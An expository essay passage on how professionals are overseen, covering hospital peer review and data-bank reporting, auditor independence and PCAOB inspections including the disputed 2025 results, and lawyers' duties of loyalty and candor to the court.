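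Gothamist concluded that the hospital didn't have to report this restriction because it was "voluntary" and the director's investigation was informal. That conclusion is doubtful under current guidance. The NPDB considers an investigation to have started when a hospital begins inquiring into a particular doctor's competence, whatever the hospital's bylaws call it. Hooper Lundy's *HHS Releases Revisions to National Practitioner Data Bank Guidebook* also quotes a rule that an agreement not to use privileges during an investigation is itself a restriction that hospitals must report. Courts have supported this approach. In December 2025, a federal judge upheld a report on a Maryland surgeon who had let his privileges expire while under investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Physician Quality Clearinghouse Beats Adverse Report Claims* (2025).

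A doctor who resigns before any inquiry begins still goes unreported. Robert Oshel, who worked at the data bank for 15 years before co-writing the ranking of licensing boards, told Gothamist that hospital staff often warn doctors to do this. The warning passes the risk to patients at the next hospital, though colleagues may see it as a kindness.

A hospital that substantially fails to report can lose its immunity for three years, but only after a federal investigation and a chance to correct the failure. The agency that runs the data bank told Gothamist that it typically responds when a hospital or a whistleblower alerts it to a problem. A hospital that does report a doctor risks a lawsuit and bad publicity.

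### Hospitals that never report

By the end of 1993, just over three years after the data bank opened, about three-quarters of American hospitals had never reported an action against a doctor's privileges. Public Citizen put the share at almost half in December 2007, and Gothamist gives a federal figure of roughly 45% for 2023. The decline doesn't show that reporting improved, because a hospital leaves this group for good after a single report. The share would normally fall even if reporting became rarer.

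Before the National Practitioner Data Bank opened, the federal government expected about 5,000 reports on hospital privileges a year, and the health care industry expected 10,000. In *State Medical Boards Fail to Discipline Doctors With Hospital Actions Against Them*, Levine, Oshel and Wolfe counted 10,672 doctors with at least one such report between 1990 and 2009, or about 550 newly reported doctors a year. Licensing boards had taken action against only 45% of them.

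A small hospital may never file a report because it has had no cases to report. Suppose, using an invented rate, that one doctor in 1,000 deserves a reportable action each year. A hospital with 30 doctors would average one case every 33 years, and would have a 37% chance of having none over those 33 years. A hospital with 500 doctors would average 16 or 17 cases in the same period, so a complete lack of reports would be very hard to explain. Singh, in *National Practitioner Data Bank*, found that a hospital's size and location help explain differences in reporting. The national percentages therefore can't show how many hospitals are hiding cases.

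GAO's audit is more revealing because its staff read the files. For seven of the 104 practitioners, the hospitals never started the process of deciding whether to report them to the data bank or a licensing board. In two of those cases, the hospital had dismissed the practitioner and noted on a form that it should begin reporting to the board immediately, but GAO found no evidence that it had. Staff had misread the policy or could not explain the omission. All five hospitals also had missing or incomplete records. GAO warns that five hospitals can't represent the whole system, but the audit suggests that some failures to report come from confusion rather than a wish to protect a colleague.

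### How far reviewers agree

Peer review also depends on whether another competent reviewer would reach the same verdict. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, 30 doctors rated 319 cases for adverse events, meaning harm from medical care. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

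Kappa is 1 when reviewers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Across all the reviewers, kappa was 0.28. For pairs of reviewers, the median was 0.26 and the range was −0.07 to 0.62.

If two reviewers each flag 20% of cases, a kappa of 0.28 means that they agree on about 77% of cases, compared with the 68% expected by chance (0.2² + 0.8²). Most of that agreement is on cases that neither flags. When the first reviewer flags a case, the second flags it only 42% of the time.

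An adverse event isn't always the result of poor care, so the study didn't directly test agreement on substandard care. That judgement may well be harder, because reviewers must also decide what a competent doctor would have done. Choosing experienced reviewers may not solve the problem, since neither years of experience nor previous peer review was significantly related to the ratings. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* reports a similar difficulty among doctors who reviewed assessments of people's ability to work. Their reliability on the main criterion was 0.39, when 0.7 would count as good.

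Adding reviewers should make verdicts more reliable. If their errors are independent, the average of *k* reviewers has a reliability of *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the reliability of one. With the kappa of 0.28 as a rough approximation of *r*, three reviewers would reach 0.54 and six would reach 0.7. Colleagues who discuss a case before voting are not independent, so a committee of six may fall short of 0.7. Reviewing many of a doctor's cases also helps, since a few mistaken verdicts then matter less.

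### Feedback without punishment

Colleagues can also influence a doctor without threatening her privileges. In "audit and feedback", someone measures how often she follows a recommended practice and shows her the result. The latest edition of Cochrane's systematic review *Audit and feedback*, published in 2026, covers 292 randomized trials found in searches up to June 2020. Because feedback was assigned at random, these trials avoid many of the problems in research on malpractice law and licensing.

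Of these trials, 177 compared feedback with no feedback on outcomes such as whether a doctor prescribed the recommended drug. The median improvement was 2.7 percentage points, and the middle half of results ran from 0 to 8.6 points. An average that gave larger trials more weight was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2), which would mean about one more patient in 16 receiving the recommended care.

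Doctors who started from a lower level tended to improve more. Feedback seemed to work better when it covered the doctor's own work, came with a plan for improvement, involved a respected colleague she already knew, and compared her with top performers. Comparing her with the average of all her peers made no significant difference.

These results are good evidence that professional judgement can improve care even when there is no penalty and no dissatisfied patient. But 39% of the trials had a high risk of bias, and many combined feedback with training or reminders. Nearly half dealt with prescribing and about a third with ordering tests, both of which are easier to measure than surgical skill or good diagnosis. In some trials, the researchers gave the feedback themselves. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a hospital committee can recognize and stop a dangerous surgeon.

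### Loyalty, money and retaliation

In a national survey published in 2010, Catherine DesRoches and colleagues found that 17% of American doctors had recently had direct personal knowledge of an impaired or incompetent colleague where they worked. Two-thirds of those doctors said they had reported the colleague. The others most often said they thought someone else was dealing with the problem, and some feared retribution. Respondents may have overstated how often they reported colleagues, so the true rate could be lower.

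Hospitals can also lose money by restricting a busy doctor. At Redding Medical Center in northern California, heart procedures were an important source of income. Other doctors at the hospital had the expertise and the records to question these procedures, but it was a patient who prompted the investigation. The hospital's doctors had told him he needed urgent bypass surgery. He sought opinions elsewhere, learned that he didn't need it and went to the FBI, which searched the hospital in 2002. Its owner, Tenet, later paid $54 million to settle the government's claims about unnecessary procedures and agreed to pay patients $395 million.

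Even when no one is protecting a profitable colleague, peer review takes time that a hospital may not reward. Officials told GAO that reviewers in veterans' hospitals do this work in addition to treating patients, and that it doesn't count towards their productivity targets.

Managers may also use review against a doctor who criticizes the hospital. Mark Fahlen, a kidney specialist in Modesto, California, complained about the nursing care at his hospital. When the hospital moved to end his privileges, a panel of doctors ruled in his favour, but the hospital's board overruled them. Fahlen sued for retaliation, and in 2014 the California Supreme Court allowed his case to continue without deciding whether retaliation had occurred. The hospital's board made the final decision in this case, whereas critics of licensing boards object that too many doctors make it there.

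## Auditors: paid by the client, inspected by others

An auditor who refuses to approve a company's accounts may lose the client. The auditor examines the company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they fairly present its position. Investors and lenders rely on that opinion, but the company pays for it. *Accounting's Big Lie*, an essay from the American watchdog group POGO, calls this a fundamental conflict of interest.

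The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Enron collapsed the next year, after Andersen had approved accounts that hid much of the company's debt. In 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which limits the other services an auditor can sell to a company it audits. The act also requires a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers who prepare the accounts, to hire the auditor, though the company still pays the auditor's fees.

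### The public watchdog

The U.S. Supreme Court described whom an auditor serves in *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984). The tax authorities were investigating $7,830 in questionable payments by the oil company Amerada Hess and demanded the files of its auditor, Arthur Young. The files included notes on weak points in the company's tax position. Amerada told the auditor not to hand over the files, and an appeals court protected the notes, much as courts protect a lawyer's preparations for trial.

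The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the comparison between auditors and lawyers. A lawyer must present the client's case in the most favourable light, but the auditor of a public company owes "ultimate allegiance" to its creditors, its shareholders and the investing public. The Court said this "public watchdog" function demands total independence from the client.

Amerada's side feared that companies would hide information from auditors if the tax authorities could read the auditors' notes. The Court replied that an auditor who was denied information could not give a clean opinion, and that responsible managers wouldn't risk losing one. This holds only if the auditor is willing to withhold a clean opinion from a client who can hire another auditor next year. The ruling did little to change the auditor's incentives, though it stated the auditor's duty clearly.

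### Who can sue a careless auditor

Investors who lose money often can't enforce that duty in court, and an older case that still shapes American law shows why. In February 1924, the accountants Touche, Niven & Co. certified that a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Co., was worth just over $1 million when it was in fact insolvent. One of the importer's employees had written $706,843 of invented sales into the ledger. A junior accountant included the figure in the total, meaning to check it later, but nobody did. The 17 invoices behind it had no shipping numbers or customers' order numbers.

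The auditors knew that Stern would show the balance sheet to lenders, and supplied 32 numbered copies. A finance company, Ultramares, relied on one of them when it lent Stern money. When Stern went bankrupt, Ultramares sued the auditors, and a jury awarded it $187,576 for negligence.

In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, Cardozo (1931) wrote for New York's highest court that the jury could find the audit negligent, but he threw out the award. The auditors owed their client a duty of care, but they owed unknown lenders only a duty not to commit fraud. Otherwise, he reasoned, a single slip could make them liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class." EBSCO's *Ultramares Case Establishes Liability for Auditors* stresses that auditors remained liable for fraud. The court ordered a new trial on that claim and held that a jury could treat gross negligence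 as evidence of fraud.

An audit fee is small compared with the sums people may lend or invest because of the auditor's opinion, so unlimited liability could drive auditors out of business. Under Cardozo's solution, the company whose own staff had falsified the books could sue for ordinary negligence, but the lender that had been misled could not.

State courts have since disagreed about how far to extend that right. In 1983, New Jersey's highest court let any reasonably foreseeable user of the accounts sue for negligence, though the legislature later narrowed the rule. New York still requires a close link between the auditor and the lender. Many states take a middle course and protect a limited group to whom the auditor knew the client intended to give the accounts.

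Federal law gives investors more help when a company sells new shares to the public. If the audited accounts in the offering documents are wrong, the auditor must prove that it made a reasonable investigation. But most investors buy existing shares on the stock market. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1976, those who sue under the main federal law against securities fraud have had to show an intent to deceive, which most courts take to include recklessness, so a merely careless auditor faces much less risk from their lawsuits.

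### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Under liability rules, the company still chooses its auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when the client loses that power. The auditors measured factories' pollution rather than their profits, so the researchers could have the pollution measured again and compare the results.

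Gujarat had required audits of highly polluting plants since 1996. Each plant hired a private auditor, who visited three times a year, took air and water samples, and reported the readings to the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But the plants in the study that reported a payment paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

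Duflo and colleagues enrolled all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose 233 for a new system. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Technical staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely the two sets of readings matched. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

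Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants that still chose and paid their own auditors. For particulates, tiny particles that come out of boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 73% of these plants as just within the legal limit, at 75% to 100% of it. The colleges found 19% in that range. They found 59% of plants above the limit, compared with 7% in the auditors' reports.

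Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but didn't end false reporting. For particulates, auditors in the new system still reported 39% of plants as just under the limit, while the colleges reported 14%.

Audit firms that worked in both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

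About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. The regulator's penalties help to explain this. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in under 10% of cases where its inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where they found pollution above ten times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly at plants that had reason to fear these penalties.

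### Four changes at once

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. An auditor who was paid more but never re-checked could simply keep the extra money. Re-checks alone would leave auditors with a reason to be lenient, since plants would still choose whom to hire. Randomly assigned auditors might still skip the samples if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking them.

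The bonuses started a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence of their effect. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year. This suggests that paying for accuracy made auditors more honest. But all the auditors in the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have caused the jump.

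The package let auditors get work without client approval and added outside re-checks. The results are strong evidence that auditors who depend on client approval can produce nearly worthless reports, and that a combination of reforms can fix most of the problem. They don't show whether auditors who no longer needed client approval would have been honest without the re-checks.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. They warn that the effects might weaken over time if the people doing the re-checks began to collude with the auditors. According to 3ie, which helped fund the study, Gujarat's regulator responded by changing its rules to make audits independent.

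Applying the same system to company accounts would be harder. A financial auditor needs time to learn how a large company works, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. In every market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. In 2002, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, supported a milder reform that would have made companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require it.

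### What American inspectors look for

Congress added inspections instead. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that inspects the auditors of public companies. The SEC appoints its board members and approves its budget. Public companies and brokers pay for most of its work through a compulsory fee, but they can't choose the inspectors.

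Every year, the PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) shows how it selects audits. Of the 64 Deloitte audits reviewed, inspectors chose 48 because of the risk of serious errors in the accounts or other risk factors and 12 at random, and a team studying particular topics chose the other four. Inspectors reviewed only parts of each audit, concentrating on difficult areas and those where they often find problems.

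Part I.A of the report contains the most serious findings, those where the inspectors believed the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The opinion may concern the financial statements or the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to keep those statements accurate. The deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits with such a finding. Deloitte had three deficient audits in 2025, a rate of 5%. In one, it had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices that a consumer-goods company used to record some of its revenue, and it had tested too small a sample of revenue in one part of the business.

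A deficiency doesn't always mean that the accounts are wrong. Inspectors often can't tell whether they are, because they see the auditor's files and the company's public statements but not the company's own books. A file can also look complete even though the auditor missed a fraud. In Gujarat, the colleges measured the pollution again, whereas American inspectors check whether the auditor had good reason to believe the figures.

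Inspectors mostly choose risky audits, so the deficiency rate also isn't an estimate for all of a firm's audits. The PCAOB cautions against comparing firms or years, since the mix of audits changes. But audits that weren't chosen for risk can have deficiencies too. In 2023, inspectors found deficiencies in nine of the 42 Deloitte audits they chose for risk and three of the other 14. Both rates are 21%, though 14 audits are too few to be conclusive.

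Inspection reports don't name the companies whose audits were deficient, so investors can't tell from them which companies' accounts to avoid. The PCAOB also keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This gives the firm a reason to improve but leaves clients and investors with less information.

Auditors often respond to a deficiency by doing more work, and sometimes the company has to correct its accounts. A firm that doesn't respond properly may face disciplinary action. The PCAOB can fine auditors, suspend individuals or cancel the registration a firm needs to audit American public companies. In 2024, it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million, its largest penalty to date, after widespread cheating on internal training tests and false statements to investigators.

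### Whether inspection makes audits better

Some foreign governments used to bar the PCAOB from inspecting local auditors of companies listed in the United States. In a 2016 study, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared these auditors with foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect. Those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report weaknesses in its internal controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulation. Inspection wasn't randomly assigned, and countries that refused it may have differed in other ways, but this is fairly good evidence of general deterrence, since the threat of inspection could affect auditors who had not yet been inspected.

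Inspectors' findings also seem to affect how auditors work. Using confidential PCAOB records, Daniel Aobdia found in 2018 that after inspectors criticized an audit, auditors did more work for that client and for other clients of the same office or partner. The extra work doesn't always improve the audit, since an auditor may spend the time documenting tests for the next inspector.

In 2020, Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett reported that share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected earnings after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the reported figures more. This doesn't prove that the figures had become more accurate, but it would be surprising if professional investors had been wrong about this for years.

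These studies make it likely that inspection improves audits, though by an uncertain amount. Firms also have a reason to improve their inspection results without improving their audits. Between 2015 and 2017, people at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. Staff revised the files for some of those audits after KPMG had issued its opinions. In 2019, KPMG agreed to pay the SEC $50 million over this conduct and over cheating on internal training exams. If the plan had worked, KPMG's deficiency rate would have fallen while its other audits stayed the same.

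### The clients of BF Borgers

BF Borgers, a small audit firm in Colorado, shows that client approval can reveal little about the quality of an audit. In May 2024, the SEC accused the firm and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, of deliberate and systematic failures affecting more than 1,500 filings by public companies. The SEC looked at filings from 369 clients that relied on the firm's work between January 2021 and June 2023, and at least three-quarters of those filings included audits or reviews that fell short of professional standards.

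According to the SEC, staff copied files from earlier audits, changed the dates and presented them as new work. The files recorded planning meetings that never took place. They also listed Borgers and a second reviewer as having approved work that neither had reviewed. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, and the SEC permanently barred both from auditing public companies.

The SEC found that BF Borgers had lied to its clients about the quality of its work, so many of them may have believed they were buying proper audits. They could observe little beyond the signed opinion they received and their ability to file accounts on time. Some may have preferred an auditor who asked few questions, but the firm could have kept its clients even if none did. One client, Trump Media, the company behind Donald Trump's social network, had to find a new auditor within days.

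PCAOB inspectors had already reported serious deficiencies in the firm's audits, but companies kept hiring it until the SEC intervened. A company looking for a cheap audit could have read those reports, but the deficiencies did not stop the firm from signing opinions. Outside oversight protected investors only once the SEC used its power to stop the firm. By then, hundreds of companies had relied on the firm's work, and many had to pay another firm to audit the same accounts again.

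### The sudden improvement in 2025

On August 13, 2026, the PCAOB published its 2025 inspection results for the six largest American audit firms. The table shows the deficiency rates for those inspections and the previous two years, as reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). The "Big Four" (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) together audit companies worth about 80% of the American stock market.

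| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The firms credit better auditing for their results. EY told Ho and Flook that its result was its best ever and followed directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Deloitte pointed to its use of AI alongside its professionals' judgement. New software could plausibly help, especially with testing data, but these statements are weak evidence that audits improved, because a firm would probably offer the same explanation if inspectors had become more lenient.

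George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, takes the sceptical side in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). He accepts that the firms may have improved somewhat, as they had the year before. But if the rate had kept falling as it had since 2022, it would have been about 17% in 2025, or 14% based on the trend of the last two years alone. He also finds it odd that the PCAOB published no explanation for such a large improvement, when it had released a staff study of the smaller one a year earlier.

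Kramer calculates that random variation would produce a fall as large as the Big Four's only about once in 14,000 times. But the calculation treats the audits from the two years as comparable, so the fall could still reflect a change in which audits the inspectors chose or how strictly they judged them.

He is suspicious mainly because of who now controls the PCAOB. In 2025, the House passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. One large law firm told auditors there had "never been a better time" to challenge inspection findings.

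Audit firms can challenge a draft inspection report before the public sees it. They have 30 days to ask the PCAOB to change it, and can then ask the SEC to review the final version. The Big Four's reports all had the same date a year earlier, but this time Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated May 21, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22. Kramer thinks the most likely explanation is that some firms persuaded the PCAOB to remove findings. EY had the latest report and the largest improvement of the four. The PCAOB's chairman, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY, and Kramer wants confirmation that they took no part in any decision about its report.

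None of this shows that anyone removed a finding. Kramer says that his explanation requires "piling one speculation on top of another", and the law keeps challenges confidential, so the PCAOB might not be able to answer him even if it had done nothing wrong. Ho and Flook also note that preliminary findings already pointed to an improvement in 2025, before the new chairman took office in February 2026, so late changes to the reports probably can't explain the whole fall. The SEC's pressure could still have affected the inspections themselves, since the previous chair had left in July 2025 after the SEC's leadership changed.

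The results for the two smaller firms fit either view. If the PCAOB had been protecting only the most powerful firms, BDO and Grant Thornton should not have improved much. BDO's rate fell by 26 percentage points, more than any of the Big Four's. But in relative terms, the Big Four's combined rate fell by about 60%, compared with 43% for BDO and 31% for Grant Thornton. Inspectors reviewed no more than 30 audits a year at each of the smaller firms, so these comparisons are rough.

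Enforcement has also fallen, with the PCAOB's fines down from a record of about $35 million in 2024. The Dutch KPMG case accounted for most of that record, so the total would probably have dropped the next year under any leadership. A sustained fall would be more worrying, but it could also mean that auditors were breaking fewer rules.

The deficiency rate rose under earlier leaders. Deloitte's went from 4% in 2020 to 21% by 2023, according to Ho and Flook. In between, the SEC removed the PCAOB's chairman and appointed a new board that promised to be tougher on auditors. Deloitte's audits may have become worse, but inspectors may also have begun to criticize work they would once have accepted. Anyone who suspects that politics explains the fall in 2025 has similar reason to doubt that the earlier rise reflects a decline in quality.

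A deficiency rate depends on both the quality of the audits and the strictness of the inspectors, and whoever appoints the inspectors' board and sets its budget can influence that strictness. The Big Four's combined rate of 8% is therefore evidence of better audits only to the extent that inspectors were as strict as before. The public evidence suggests that audits probably improved somewhat and inspectors probably became somewhat less strict, but there is no reliable way to tell how much each contributed to the change.

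Later corrections to company accounts could help, because they don't depend on the PCAOB's judgement, but serious errors may take years to emerge. A quicker test would be to have people independent of the SEC and the audit firms re-inspect a random sample of the same files, as the engineering colleges re-checked readings in Gujarat. Short of that, Kramer suggests that audit committees ask their auditors for the draft findings. He also argues that Congress could probably obtain them despite the confidentiality rules.

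## Duties that override the client's wishes: loyalty and candor to the court

The Supreme Court contrasted lawyers, who take the client's side, with auditors, whom it called public watchdogs. But a lawyer can behave improperly even when her client is satisfied. She breaches her fiduciary duty if she secretly profits at the client's expense, and her duty of candor if she wins by misleading the judge.

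### Loyalty without proof of loss

A fiduciary may not act for someone whose interests conflict with her client's, or profit from her position, unless the client agrees after learning the relevant facts. She must therefore disclose anything that might divide her loyalty, such as a commission from the company whose product she recommends. She must also work with reasonable care, though courts usually treat careless work as malpractice rather than as a breach of fiduciary duty. In an article on financial advice, Facciolo quotes Justice Cardozo, who wrote in 1928 that a trustee must meet a standard "stricter than the morals of the market place".

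A client who has lost nothing can't win a malpractice claim but can win a claim for disloyalty. In *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), an English family trust owned a minority of the shares in a textile company. The trust's solicitor, Tom Boardman, and a member of the family bought most of the other shares with their own money and reorganized the business. The trust gained about £47,000 and the two men about £75,000. Another member of the family sued, and the House of Lords ruled by three to two that the men had to give up their profit, though they could keep generous pay for their work. They had acted honestly, but they had used information that came to them through the trust, without properly informed consent. American courts can also make a disloyal lawyer return her fee even if the client can't prove a loss.

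This remedy suits credence goods because a client often can't show what a loyal adviser would have achieved, but it works only if someone discovers the conflict of interest.

Suppose a retired teacher asks an adviser where to put $100,000. He can sell her either of two similar deferred annuities, which are savings contracts that pay an income later. One grows at 3% a year and the other at 3.25%. The first earns him a bigger commission, so he recommends it and doesn't mention the other. Ten years later she has about $134,400, but the other annuity would have given her about $137,700. She has no reason to suspect that his disloyalty cost her $3,300, and she recommends him to her friends.

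Clients may not know they are paying for advice. FA Magazine's *Fiduciary Rule Fight Brews While Bad Financial Advisors Multiply* cites a survey in which most investors in their 60s and 70s either weren't sure what fees they paid or wrongly believed they paid none.

### Better annuities, fewer brokers

The effect of a fiduciary duty is easier to measure in financial advice than in medicine or law, where few comparable professionals lack one. American investment advisers owe a fiduciary duty under federal law, whereas brokers, who mostly earn commissions, long owed one only in states whose courts had imposed it. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025), in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, used this difference between states to study sales of deferred annuities, comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders.

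They found that fiduciary duty raised risk-adjusted returns by 25 basis points, or a quarter of a percentage point, the same as the gap between the teacher's two annuities. It also reduced the entry of affected firms by 16%.

These results could have two explanations. In a 2020 presentation, Bhattacharya and colleagues noted that supporters of the duty expected it to make distorted advice more expensive for the firms that gave it, while opponents expected it to raise firms' fixed costs, such as compliance staff, without improving the advice. Higher fixed costs could still raise average returns by driving out the worst firms, even if no surviving firm changed its advice. The researchers modeled how firms decide whether to enter the market and what to recommend, and found that both effects mattered. In their simulations, making the duty stricter continued to improve the advice.

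The simulation results depend on the model being right. The study covers a single type of product, and some savers who couldn't find a broker may have gone without advice. Still, this is rare causal evidence that a duty of loyalty can improve work that clients struggle to judge. It also counts somewhat against Facciolo, who thinks the debate should have focused on particular practices that create conflicts rather than on who should be a fiduciary. A general duty changed what people bought, though banning the worst commissions might have changed it more.

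Clients seldom notice disloyal advice, so lawsuits over individual sales probably don't explain the whole effect. A brokerage that fears a few large claims may tell all its brokers to stop recommending the worst products.

### What a lawyer must tell the judge

A lawyer's duty of candor to the court limits her loyalty to the client. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3, which states have adopted with changes, sets out this duty. Pullman & Comley's *Candor in the Legal Profession* explains that, under the rule, a lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court or offer evidence she knows is false. She must correct any false statement she has already made on an important point. If she learns later that her client or a witness she called gave false evidence on such a point, she must take reasonable steps to correct it, including telling the judge if necessary.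 These duties apply even when meeting them means revealing information she would otherwise have to keep confidential.

A lawyer must also reveal law that hurts her client. If the state's highest court has rejected the argument she is about to make, and her opponent has missed the decision, she has to tell the judge about it because it is directly adverse and binding in that state. She may then argue that the decision was wrong or that her client's case is different. According to the commentary that the Nebraska Judicial Branch publishes with its version of the rule, she need not give "a disinterested exposition of the law". She also generally doesn't have to volunteer harmful facts. If she knows of a bystander who saw her client run a red light, she can usually leave the other side to find him, though she can't lie if they ask.

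Jurisdictions differ over how to correct a falsehood. Under the Texas rule, as given in the University of Houston Law Center's *III. ADVOCATE*, a lawyer who has offered false evidence must first try to persuade the client to let her correct it, and take other steps, including disclosure, only if that fails. According to the State Bar of Arizona's *ER 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal*, a lawyer who has withdrawn from a case must still act if she discovers that the client defrauded the court while she represented him. Her duty lasts until the appeals are over. According to the D.C. Bar, a lawyer in Washington, D.C., need not correct her own earlier statement if doing so would reveal a protected confidence.

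### A client who plans to lie

Loyalty and candor are hardest to reconcile when the client is on trial for a serious crime. In February 1977, Emanuel Whiteside stabbed Calvin Love to death during an argument over marijuana in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. Whiteside told his lawyer, Gary Robinson, that he hadn't seen a gun but was convinced that Love was reaching for one. About a week before the trial, he said for the first time that he had seen "something metallic" in Love's hand. When Robinson asked about this, Whiteside replied, "If I don't say I saw a gun, I'm dead."

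Robinson had already explained that self-defence didn't require a gun, only a reasonable belief that Love had one nearby. He warned that if Whiteside lied, he would tell the court and try to withdraw from the case. Whiteside testified without saying he had seen anything metallic, and the jury convicted him of second-degree murder. He then argued that Robinson's threats had denied him the effective help of a lawyer, which the Constitution guarantees.

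In *Nix v. Whiteside* (1986), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this claim. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for five of them, held that the right to a lawyer doesn't include help with perjury. In his opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, he reasoned that a lawyer must keep a client's admission of guilt secret but not his announced plan to commit another crime. He saw little difference between planning to lie under oath and planning to bribe a witness.

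The other four justices agreed with the result but not with all of Burger's reasoning. Justice Brennan objected that the Court had no power to write ethical rules for lawyers in state courts. Justice Stevens warned that a lawyer who treats a new recollection as a lie could suppress the truth, because an honest witness may remember a detail late. Whiteside, however, had made his motive for changing his account unusually plain.

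Monroe Freedman, a law professor, had taken the opposite view 20 years earlier in *Professional Responsibility of the Criminal Defense Lawyer*. He argued that a defence lawyer must learn all the facts, keep the client's secrets and be candid with the court, and can't do all three if the client intends to lie. Freedman thought the lawyer should make every effort to dissuade the client but say nothing if the client lied anyway (Canadian Lawyer, 2015). Several judges, including Burger, wanted Freedman disciplined. *Getting Honest About Client Perjury* (Freedman, 2008) describes disbarment proceedings that were dismissed after four months.

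Freedman worried that a defendant who expected his lawyer to report him would tell her less. She then couldn't talk him out of a lie she didn't know about, or build a defence on facts he had hidden. Robinson could stop Whiteside only because Whiteside had been frank with him. A defendant who had read the Supreme Court's decision might have claimed from the start that he saw a gun.

Freedman's critics reply that confidentiality has never been unlimited, and that a lawyer who questions a witness she knows to be lying is helping to commit a crime. They can also point to alternatives, which Bender (1986) reviewed in *Nix v. Whiteside* shortly before the Court ruled. Withdrawing often just moves the problem, since the client can hide the truth from his next lawyer. Some courts allow a compromise in which the client tells his story without questions from the lawyer, who doesn't rely on it in her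 closing speech. But the jury still hears the lie, and an experienced prosecutor will guess why the lawyer is silent.

Nobody has good evidence on how many clients the rule makes less open, because researchers can't listen to clients' conversations with their lawyers. The rule applies only to what a lawyer actually knows. If she suspects that a criminal defendant is lying, she must let him testify. Some lawyers therefore avoid questions that might confirm a suspicion, which keeps them within the rule but defeats much of its purpose. Freedman was right that the rule discourages frankness, but that doesn't settle whether a lawyer who knows about a lie should help present it.

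### The English rule

In England, a barrister must act in her client's best interests, but the profession's code makes that duty subject to her duty to the court, and she must not knowingly or recklessly mislead a judge. English rules still protect a lying client's secret more firmly than the ABA rule does. If a client admits to his barrister that he lied in evidence and won't let her correct it, she must stop acting for him but may not tell the court why. Under the ABA rule, a lawyer would have to tell the judge if nothing else would put the matter right.

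### An opponent who is paid to look

A litigant's opponent receives a copy of every brief and benefits from finding mistakes in it. Judges and their clerks can also check a statement of law by reading the cases.

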